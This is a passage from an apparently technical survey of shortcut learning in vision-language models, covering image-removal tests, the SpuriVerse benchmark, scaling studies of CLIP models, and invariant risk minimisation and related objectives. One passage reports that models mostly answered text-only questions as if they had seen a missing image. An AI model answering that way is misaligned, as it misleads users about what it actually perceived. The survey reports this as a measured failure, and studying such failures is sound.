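- Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, wrote 522 questions about what an image or video implies, such as why someone stops running after a bus. Models answer in their own words.
- Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two options, so guessing earns 50%. Models that can't run without an image received a plain grey one.

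| Test | Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues, MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% |
| *KMMMU* | Gemini-3-Flash | 45.2% | 20.4% |
| Singla and colleagues, original questions | Six open models | 40–69% | 5–9% |
| *Science Edge Evaluation* | Average of 28 models | 35.5% | 21.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-6-astra | 53.6% | 6.6% |
| Kang and colleagues | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 93.5% | 55.2% |
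| Kang and colleagues | GPT-6-Luna | 88.4% | 54.3% |

The differences come from the questions at least as much as from the models. A model can guess among options but rarely guesses a free-form answer correctly. Asadi and colleagues also calculate their percentages by dividing accuracy without the image by accuracy with it, without subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. By that measure, the weakest model in the HumanVQA test, a version of CLIP, keeps 85% of its accuracy without the image (48.6% against 57.3%), while Gemini-3.8-Flash keeps 59%. But CLIP's accuracy without the image is at chance, and its percentage is high because it gains little from the image.

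A similar problem affects the filter that Asadi and colleagues propose, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This discards questions that a model guessed by luck along with those that give away their answers. The filter removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy *with* images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Random guessing among the five options would earn 20%, so the filter must have kept many questions that the model tends to get wrong. Asadi and colleagues advise against reading the filtered scores as absolute measures.

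Singla and colleagues varied the wording instead. They had a model write new questions for the same 540 images from the images alone. All eleven models tested did worse on these. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, fell from 50.2% to 15.9%. But since the six open models got at most 9% of the original questions right without the image, the loss of textual clues can hardly explain a drop of 34 points. The new questions were probably just harder, a possibility Singla and colleagues acknowledge.

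A model that can answer from the text may still use the image when it has one. A person with the right knowledge could answer some of the science questions in *Look on Demand* without the image, and there is nothing wrong with a model doing the same. But it does seem wrong for a model to answer as if it had seen an image it wasn't given. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, only 9.2% of the text-only answers pointed out that an image was missing.

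Removing the images also cannot detect a shortcut that relies on something in the image. A model that answers "race" whenever a track appears will fail without the video, and so will a model that recognises running. GPT-6-astra's fall from 53.6% to 6.6% therefore shows that it uses the images and videos, but not whether it uses the right part of them. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from the models in their study and attributed 53% to errors of perception. The largest single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue.

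### Misleading cues inside the image

To test for visual shortcuts, Yang and colleagues searched through the mistakes of GPT-4o, a strong model from 2024. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then judged that a spurious cue could explain 1,717 of these errors and proposed the cues. Human annotators checked these cases and kept 194. In a typical case, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, which might lead a model to say the weather is rainy.

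Yang and colleagues then tested whether the cue had caused the error. For each case, they used an image generator to produce ten scenes with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer, such as ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without one. They kept the case if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The 124 cases they kept make up SpuriVerse, with one original image and ten synthetic images each.

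This comes close to an intervention on the cue, so it is much better evidence of a shortcut than counting how often tracks occur with "race". But the threshold is rather loose. With ten images in each group, a model that is right half the time on both would show a gap of three or more images in the expected direction about 13% of the time by chance. Among three such models, at least one would do so about 35% of the time if their errors were independent. Some of the 124 patterns may therefore be due to chance.

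Yang and colleagues tested 15 models:

| Questions | Lowest score | Highest score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images with a misleading cue | 15.3% | 37.9% | 15.3% |
| Synthetic images with a misleading cue | 23.4% | 51.5% | 47.0% |
| Random questions from the same benchmarks | 64.0% | 85.5% | 82.7% |

Every model did worse on the original images than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. Accuracy was 35 to 67 points lower on these images than on the random questions. This gap overstates the effect of the cues because the original images all come from GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o was bound to do badly on them, and other models often fail on the same difficult images. The synthetic images avoid some of this bias, and their gap is 30 to 50 points. That comparison is still imperfect, because it compares generated images with ordinary photographs, and patterns chosen for their large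 effects with questions chosen at random.

SpuriVerse also doesn't show how common these errors are. The 194 cases that passed human review make up 1.7% of GPT-4o's mistakes. The true share may well be higher, since GPT-4o did the first round of sorting and could have missed cues that it was relying on. But the benchmark is a collection of failures, so a score of 37.9% on it doesn't mean that a model takes shortcuts on most questions.

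Warning the models about spurious features helped somewhat. When the prompt told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without using them, its score on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score only to 25.0%.

Fine-tuning helped far more. Yang and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some of the patterns and tested them on others. For example, a model trained on umbrellas might be tested on ski poles.

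| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen patterns | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen patterns | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original images with misleading cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with misleading cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary images together | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

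Training on the synthetic images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen patterns but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues infer that the models had learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that they had needed shortcuts to reach their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions. But the models could instead have learned a new shortcut, which is to avoid the obvious answer. The most conspicuous cue suggests the wrong answer in every synthetic training image, so this shortcut would succeed on every unseen pattern and fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary images to the training data should weaken it, and with them the models did recover part of their ordinary accuracy while losing some of the gain on unseen patterns. That result is consistent with both explanations.

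### Model size and data size

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public CLIP-type models from 16 families to study the effect of scale. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They were tested without further training. Each model was given descriptions such as "a photo of a truck car" and "a photo of a sedan car", and classified an image by choosing the description whose representation was most similar to the image's.

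The experimenters measure robustness by worst-group accuracy. They divide the test images into groups by correct label and spurious cue, and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. On CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour and the cue is gender, which gives four groups. On UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars in composite images. It has two cues, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight groups. One of these is country cars on a city street next to a traffic light. The experimenters measure general ability on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

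The table shows rank correlations over the 194 models. A value of 1 would mean that the model with more of the property always does better, and a value near 0 would mean that the property doesn't predict the ranking.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
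| Number of visual tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models are better at recognising objects and somewhat better at ignoring a single cue, but size does not predict how well they resist two cues at once. Since larger models are often trained on more data, Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. Its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average, but the differences range from −48 to +35 points, and some pairs share a model because the 26 pairs come from only 29 models. That average is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, so it is poor evidence that size does harm, though the results are good evidence that size does not reliably help.

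Worst-group accuracy can be low for reasons other than shortcuts. For example, a model that calls too many cars "urban" will do badly on country cars against any background. Comparing groups helps separate these causes. Model size correlates with accuracy at 0.52 when both cues agree with the label, but at only 0.16 when both conflict with it. The correlation with data size is about the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54). Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context agrees with the label.

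Finer visual detail seems to help. In seven matched comparisons, cutting the image into larger patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average, though the same change made little difference on CelebA. The UrbanCars drop is consistent with models relying on the background when their features lose part of the causal scene.

The evidence that training data matter is more mixed than the correlations suggest. Sarridis and colleagues attribute a gain of up to 25 points to curation, the selection of better image-text pairs. That is the gap in average UrbanCars score between models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set of two billion pairs (78.7%), and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered set of similar size (54.1%). The models themselves also differ, so their design may explain part of the gap. Other pairs of datasets in the same study show less of a gain. Models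 trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered set, and models trained on CommonPool-1B, its unfiltered counterpart, both average 62.0%, although on CelebA those trained on the filtered set score much higher (81.1% against 52.7%).

Averages from the CommonPool series also suggest that the benefit of larger datasets levels off. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rises from 21% with 13 million pairs to 41% with 128 million and 62% with a billion, but is 61% with 12.8 billion. The averages cover different models, so they are only a rough guide.

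### The dispute over web data

CLIP loses much less accuracy than classifiers trained on ImageNet when the style or source of the photographs changes, and before these results many researchers took this as evidence that web-scale training largely solves the problem. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible reasons for CLIP's advantage: the size of the training set, its variety, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss. Variety explained most of it, and the other four contributed little.

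Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the usual test sets target the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and so may miss other weaknesses in models trained on other data. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, sorts photographs of each animal by background and picks two backgrounds between which a CLIP model's accuracy drops sharply, such as snow and grass for polar bears. CLIP models with various designs and training sets shared these weaknesses, while ImageNet models were much less affected.

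A CLIP model's errors determined which backgrounds went into CounterAnimal, so it has the opposite bias from the earlier tests and can't show that CLIP is less robust than ImageNet models overall. The two findings are compatible, because training on varied web data weakens correlations specific to ImageNet but leaves those that are common across the web, such as the one between polar bears and snow.

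Wang and colleagues found that larger models and better training data both reduced the drop. Their result on data quality broadly agrees with the study of 194 models, but their result on model size seems to conflict with it. However, CounterAnimal varies only the background, and Sarridis and colleagues also found that larger models tended to do better when there was only one cue. But their matched comparisons on CelebA showed no such benefit, so whether size helps remains open even for single cues.

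The largest of the 194 models is small by current standards, and there is less evidence on bigger models that generate text. In SpuriVerse, Llama-3.2 with 90 billion parameters did better than the 11-billion version on ordinary questions (78.2% against 73.1%) but worse on synthetic images with misleading cues (38.1% against 42.6%). The results are more encouraging for reliance on the question alone. Across the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, accuracy ranges from 57% to 94% with the image and from 49% to 60% without it. The best models therefore do better because they get more from the image, at least on these questions.

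### Whether the training objective is the cause

Most of the evidence above bears only on whether models use shortcuts, not on whether ERM makes them do so. Zhang and colleagues argue from their image-removal test that the standard objective does little to keep the visual encoder faithful to the image. But they tested a single finished model and never varied the objective, so the test can't show that a different objective would have produced a different result. A model trained another way might also answer 57% of those science questions from the text. Asadi and colleagues give a similar account of the cause but call it a hypothesis, and they ask for controlled training experiments to test it.

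Some of the results suggest that the cause is the data instead. When Yang and colleagues kept ordinary supervised fine-tuning and changed only the examples, accuracy on unseen misleading cues roughly doubled. The 194 models all learned mainly by matching images with text, but three of them with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 31%, 74% and 86%. Models trained with similar objectives can evidently differ greatly in how much they rely on shortcuts.

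Critics of ERM can reply that this is their complaint, because an objective that allows both outcomes does not guarantee the better one. Showing that the objective matters requires training the same model on the same data with a different loss. Pezeshki and colleagues did this on CelebA with their penalty on large output scores, but they trained an image classifier, and the spurious cue was known. For vision-language models, comparable evidence has to come from trials of the proposed remedies.

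## What does invariant risk minimisation ask of a model?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training objective meant to discourage a model from using correlations that are stronger in some environments than in others. The goal is a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The idea grew out of a statistical method for finding causes.

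### Invariant causal prediction

A forecast of burglaries from their direct causes would stay accurate in a week when the city closed its ice-cream stands, while a forecast from ice-cream sales would not. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this difference into a test. They assume that the relation between an outcome and the full set of its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on any variable except the outcome itself. Given data from several environments, their procedure has three steps:

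1. Take every subset of the variables and predict the outcome from it in each environment.
2. Reject the subset if the regression weights or the spread of the errors differ between environments by more than chance would explain.
3. Keep the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every variable in the result is a true cause. The true set of causes passes its test at least that often, and when it does, any variable shared by all the passing subsets must belong to it. The method can miss true causes, however. With a single environment, for example, even the empty subset passes, so the result is empty.

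The method doesn't require anyone to know which variables the interventions changed. But the number of subsets doubles with each additional variable, and 30 variables already give more than a billion. Arjovsky and colleagues add that the method needs meaningful variables, whereas an image consists of pixels, which don't cause one another. A model has to extract something like "jump" or "track" before anyone can ask which has a stable link with the answer. IRM tries to extract the variables and select the stable ones at the same time.

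### A small example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three variables, where $N(0,s)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $s$:

$$X_1 = N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause, $X_1$, and its effect, $X_2$. The two training environments have $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$.

| Variables used | Best weights, $\sigma^2=10$ | Best weights, $\sigma^2=20$ | Mean squared errors |
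|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

ERM uses both variables but relies almost entirely on the effect, because this reduces the error to less than a tenth of the error from using the cause alone. If someone then fixes $X_2$ at 1,000, the predictions are wrong by about 900. The rule that uses only $X_1$ is unaffected, and it is the only one in the table whose best weights are the same in both environments.

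Invariant causal prediction would reject even this rule, because the rule's errors are more spread out in the second environment. IRM is less strict, since it requires only that the best prediction be the same in every environment.

### The two-level problem

IRM divides the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. With $R^e$ as the risk in environment $e$, the problem is

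$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The first part is the usual training error, summed over environments. The constraint is that no other classifier using the same features would predict better in any single environment.

Suppose $\Phi$ records only whether a video shows a track, and the answer for videos with a track is "race" 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. For these videos, the best classifier gives "race" a probability of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. No classifier is optimal in both, so the constraint rules this representation out. A representation of the action can satisfy the constraint if the answer depends on the action in the same way in both environments. A representation that records nothing can also satisfy it if each answer has the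 same frequency in both environments, which is why the objective also includes the training error.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, an essay by one of the four inventors of IRM, restates the constraint for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers as

$$Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$$

where $E$ is the environment. Once we know the features, learning which environment an example came from tells us nothing more about the answer. The condition has the same form as the independence that Li and colleagues read off their causal graph for VideoQA, with the environment in place of the complement scene.

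The problem is hard to solve because every change to $\Phi$ also changes the best classifier in each environment, so each step of the search over $\Phi$ requires finding those classifiers again. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, study a simple version with a linear model, two environments, and a representation that only selects variables. They prove that deciding whether any useful invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even if the covariances in both environments are known exactly, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and they also propose an efficient method for data that satisfy extra conditions.

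### From the constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that gradient descent can minimise when training a neural network. They add a term $\lambda\, D(w,\Phi,e)$ to each environment's risk, where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

The squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment can grow as the model approaches the invariant solution, which makes it a poor penalty even though it is the obvious choice for $D$. In the small example, let the features be $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and let the classifier use only the first feature. The invariant solution has $c=0$. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the best classifier needs an ever larger weight on the second feature to compensate. With $\sigma^2=10$, the squared distance is about 84 at $c=0.1$ and over 8,000 at $c=0.01$,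 and then drops to zero at exactly $c=0$. Because the distance grows as $c$ approaches zero, gradient descent would move away from the solution.

A better measure is the gradient of the risk with respect to the classifier, which is zero when the classifier is optimal. For squared error (leaving out a constant factor), the squared gradient in this example is $100c^2$. It falls from 1 at $c=0.1$ to 0.01 at $c=0.01$ and 0 at $c=0$, so gradient descent now moves towards the solution.

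One loophole remains. A model could shrink its features and enlarge its classifier weights by the same factor, which leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty as small as it likes. The remedy is to fix the classifier. This costs nothing, because $\Phi$ can absorb any change that $w$ would have made. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number fixed at 1 is enough. $\Phi$ then produces the final score itself, and the practical objective, IRMv1, is

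$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The number $w$ stays at 1 throughout training. The gradient shows whether multiplying all the model's scores by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in environment $e$. With cross-entropy, larger scores mean more confident answers, so the penalty is zero when the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall in any environment. A model that relies on a shortcut whose strength varies between environments can't meet this condition, because the confidence that suits one environment is wrong for another.

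If $\lambda$ is zero, only the training error counts and IRMv1 becomes ERM. A large $\lambda$ gives invariance priority over training error. The penalty is only an approximation because it can be zero for a predictor that isn't invariant, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge. It is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

### Colored MNIST

The standard demonstration uses handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green to match its final label, but made the colour disagree with the label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. This fixes how well each cue can do by itself:

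| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled training data, and it is right more often than shape when the two disagree. Because of the random flips, shape does not fully determine the label, so ERM would favour colour however much data it had from these two environments.

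The IRMv1 penalty can reverse this preference. Compare a model that follows colour with 85% confidence and a model that follows shape with 75% confidence:

| | Colour model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, first training environment | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Loss, second training environment | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Sum of the training losses | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| IRMv1 penalty before weighting | 0.015 | 0 |
| Loss at test | 1.72 | 0.56 |

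The colour model is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second, while the shape model's confidence is right in both. The penalty is so small that the shape model has the lower total only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the images and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
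|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network's training accuracy exceeded the 85% that colour alone allows, presumably because it memorised some of the images. The IRM network was about 17 points less accurate than ERM in training but about 50 points more accurate at test. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of the network trained without colour, even though nothing in its training identified colour as the spurious cue. It was not perfectly invariant, and Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this is because few images had extreme scores.

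### What the environments have to provide

IRM can discard a shortcut only if the shortcut's strength varies between the training environments. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, the data would not have shown that colour was less reliable than shape. The link between the causal features and the answer must also stay the same across environments. If annotators in one environment write "run" for a jog and those in another write "race", even a perfect representation of the action fails the invariance test. IRM also requires each example to be labelled with its environment.

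Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested the first of these conditions on text. They trained one linear layer on top of a fixed pretrained language encoder, using either ERM or IRMv1, so only the objective differed. In one task, the model had to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. The researchers chose a meaningless word for each genre and inserted these words into the descriptions. The inserted word matched the genre in 70% of descriptions in one training environment, 90% in the other and 0% at test. ERM's accuracy fell from 81.2% on data like the training set to 14.7% at test, while IRM's fell from 79.0% to 72.8%.

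They ran nine such experiments, with shortcuts that came from the label, from a common cause or from selection. IRM did better than ERM at test in all nine, by 7 to 58 points, but worse on data like the training set, by 2 to 12 points. When the two environments were identical, IRM did no better than ERM, but even a small difference in the shortcut's strength was often enough for IRM to help. The experiments compare the objectives like for like, although the test completely reversed the planted shortcut, which favours IRM. Results on naturally occurring text environments have been less encouraging, and Lopez-Paz concedes that there was only limited evidence that IRM is better than ERM.

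The choice of $\lambda$ mattered when the same study tested a more realistic shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews, mostly pairing Morgan Freeman with praise and Adam Sandler with criticism. When the name contradicted the review, ERM was right 57.4% of the time and IRM with $\lambda=100$ was right 67.1% of the time. But on reviews without an added name, ERM scored 75.9% and IRM 71.6%. With $\lambda=10$, IRM was slightly more accurate than ERM across all test conditions combined, but much more sensitive to the names than with $\lambda=100$.

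The loss of accuracy is inherent in the method, because a correlation that varies between environments can still be useful. In a version of the cow-and-camel task that Gu and colleagues describe, the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one training environment and 70% in the other. Ignoring the background may reduce accuracy in any new environment where it still matches the animal more than half the time.

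The number of training environments needed is uncertain. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and different enough. The number required can grow with the number of dimensions. They have no such proof for nonlinear models, though two environments were enough for Colored MNIST.

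The developer must also choose how to divide the data. Random halves of one dataset are useless because they have the same correlations. Dividing by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations or destroy the stable one. Peters and colleagues show that a split preserves the causal relation if it depends on something the outcome doesn't influence, such as an earlier event. By this standard, dividing videos by recording date is safer than dividing them by answer.

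### Two related objectives

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest loss in any group of training examples instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R^g(\theta)$$

This protects a model against any new mixture of the groups, but not against conditions more extreme than all of them. If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time in every mixture, and the colour model still has a lower worst loss than the shape model, 0.51 against 0.56. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead form one group for each combination of label and spurious cue, so waterbirds on land are a group of their own, however rare they are. This makes the method much more powerful, but the developer has to know what the cue is and label it in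 the training data.

Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, which leaves the method nothing to improve. With standard settings on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM and group DRO both classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM 25.0%.

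Risk extrapolation (REx), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), assumes that differences between the training environments may be larger at test time. Its simpler version adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e R^e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(\theta)\big)$$

The colour model's losses differ between the two environments, so it incurs the penalty and the shape model doesn't. On Colored MNIST this version of REx scored 68.7% at test, against 66.9% for IRM and 22.3% for group DRO over the two environments. The experimenters note that they tuned some of the results in this comparison on the test set. REx requires equal losses, while IRM requires a shared best classifier. If one environment is inherently noisier, REx can equalise the losses only by doing worse in the easier one, which gives IRM the advantage. REx did better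 than IRM on versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of digits or colours also changed between environments.

### Environments for question answering

Datasets of questions about images rarely come with environment labels, but developers can divide the data into environments in several ways. Separate datasets or groups of annotators are natural environments because patterns differ between them. One group might mostly choose pictures of tennis for questions about sport, and another pictures of football. Developers can also divide questions by type, or put differently worded versions of each question into different environments. For language models, Lopez-Paz suggests treating prompts as environments, by asking the same question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers have in common. He only sketches this idea and reports no experiments on it.

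Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization*, applied the idea to visual question answering. Their model has one feature extractor $f_\theta$ for all environments and a separate linear classifier $W_e$ for each, and a penalty draws the classifiers together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\{W_e\}}\ \sum_e\sum_{(x,y)\in e}\ell\big(W_e f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e(W_e)$$

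At test time the model uses the average of the classifiers. The penalty compares the classifiers directly, much like the distance that Arjovsky and colleagues rejected, and has the same flaw, because the model can reduce the variance by making the features larger and the weights smaller. Teney and colleagues got better results when they divided the differences by the size of the weights. This fixes the flaw, although they did it to make $\lambda$ easier to tune. They offer no guarantee that training will find an invariant solution.

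Their main test was VQA-CP v2. Each question in the dataset has one of 65 types, such as "What sport…", and they randomly assigned the types to 15 environments. They also tried grouping the questions automatically by the words they contain. The results below exclude questions answered with yes, no or a number.

| Training | Data like the training set | VQA-CP test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 54.7% | 43.3% |
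| Random environments | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| Environments from automatic groups | 54.1% | 46.4% |
| Environments from question types | 53.9% | 47.6% |
| Separate classifiers without the penalty | 40.8% | 39.1% |

The gain of about four points depends on both the penalty and the division into environments, since random environments gave almost no gain. But dividing by question type uses knowledge of the shortcut, because VQA-CP changes the answers according to the opening words of the question. The automatic groups, which gave about 70% of the gain, are better evidence that the method can work with less guidance.

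The set-up also differs from Colored MNIST, where both environments contain the same cue at different strengths. Here, most "What sport…" questions end up in one or a few environments and the others have none, so the link between "What sport" and "tennis" is mostly either present or absent. The results therefore support dividing the data more than they support the exact condition that IRM imposes.

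Two further trials brought smaller gains. GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about photographs, lists alternative wordings for about 17% of its training questions, such as "Do you see a fence?" for "Is there a fence in the scene?" Teney and colleagues made four environments, each containing one wording of every question. This helped when training data were scarce but made no noticeable difference with the full dataset. Adding the alternative wordings to the training data did not help. In the other trial, they treated VQA v2 and a similar dataset, Visual Genome, as two environments. Accuracy on VQA v2 was 63.8%, against 63.3% when they pooled the two, and the gain held up over repeated runs.

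The environments in the VQA-CP and GQA trials differ in their questions, so they can expose shortcuts in the wording but are poorly suited to exposing shortcuts in the image. If tracks appear with "race" equally often in every group of questions, the link looks invariant and the model may keep it. Removing the link requires environments in which the scenery varies. Li and colleagues later created such environments for video by swapping clips.

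## When does invariance training beat ordinary training?

Colored MNIST suits IRM unusually well because it has only one shortcut, colour, whose strength differs between two labelled environments, and every combination of shape and colour occurs in both. Most objections to IRM concern tasks where one of these conditions fails.

### How many environments the linear case needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that each label $y=\pm1$ comes with invariant features $z_c$ and environmental features $z_e$:

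$$z_c\sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features have the same mean and variance everywhere, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment. The model's input is a mixture of the two, and the model could in principle recover both from it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume unlimited data from each environment, so there is no sampling error. They prove that for a linear mixture, except in degenerate cases, IRM does not use the environmental features if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

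With too few training environments, IRM can treat an unstable combination of features as invariant. Suppose two environmental features each have variance 1. When the label is $+1$, their means are 1 and 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 and 1 in the second. Neither feature passes IRM's test alone, because the strength of its correlation with the label changes between environments. But their sum has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2 in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. The sum therefore passes the test, and IRM training favours using it because it lowers the training loss. If both features' correlations with the label reverse at test time, the sum points to the wrong label. Adding a third training environment in which both means are 1 would make the sum fail the test, since its mean there is 2.

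The combined environmental signal can even be stronger than the invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, in that case, a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy IRM and make fewer training errors than the ideal invariant predictor.

This objection is serious because real images have many background features and developers rarely have more than a handful of environments. It also helps explain why IRM does well in demonstrations. Grunenwald and colleagues needed only two environments for a text encoder that outputs 768 numbers, but they had planted only one shortcut.

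### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

With a nonlinear model, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. They draw balls around the means of the environmental features in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. The representation keeps only the invariant features inside the balls but all features outside them, where the predictor behaves like the ERM solution.

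Hardly any training example falls outside the balls, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. In one version of the construction, with 1,000 environmental features, at most about one example in 37 trillion falls outside them. But if a new environment's mean is far from the training means, almost all of its examples fall outside. If the correlations in that environment are reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to REx and similar objectives.

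This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. The result is also an example of the general limit on learning outside the range of the training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. It does not apply to Colored MNIST, because red and green digits of every kind appear in all the environments, but it would apply if one environment were photographs from one country and another were drawings from a different country.

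### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that can occur even with few features and test data close to the training data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test. Shape is now the better cue, which should make the task easier.

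The trouble comes from replacing the exact constraint with the gradient penalty. IRM requires the average label to be the same in every environment for each value of the representation. Write $o$ for the model's output. With squared error, a zero IRMv1 penalty requires only one equation per environment:

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[(o-y)\,o\big]=0$$

A model can satisfy this by being overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. For cases where shape indicates $+1$, the table compares the true average label with the output IRMv1 produces when $\lambda$ is very large.

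| Colour | Average label, first environment | Average label, second environment | IRMv1's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with shape | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Disagrees with shape | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The output is too high in the first row and too low in the second, and the two errors cancel in both environments. The predictor relies on colour even more than ERM does, as its loss at test shows:

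| Loss (half the squared error) | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

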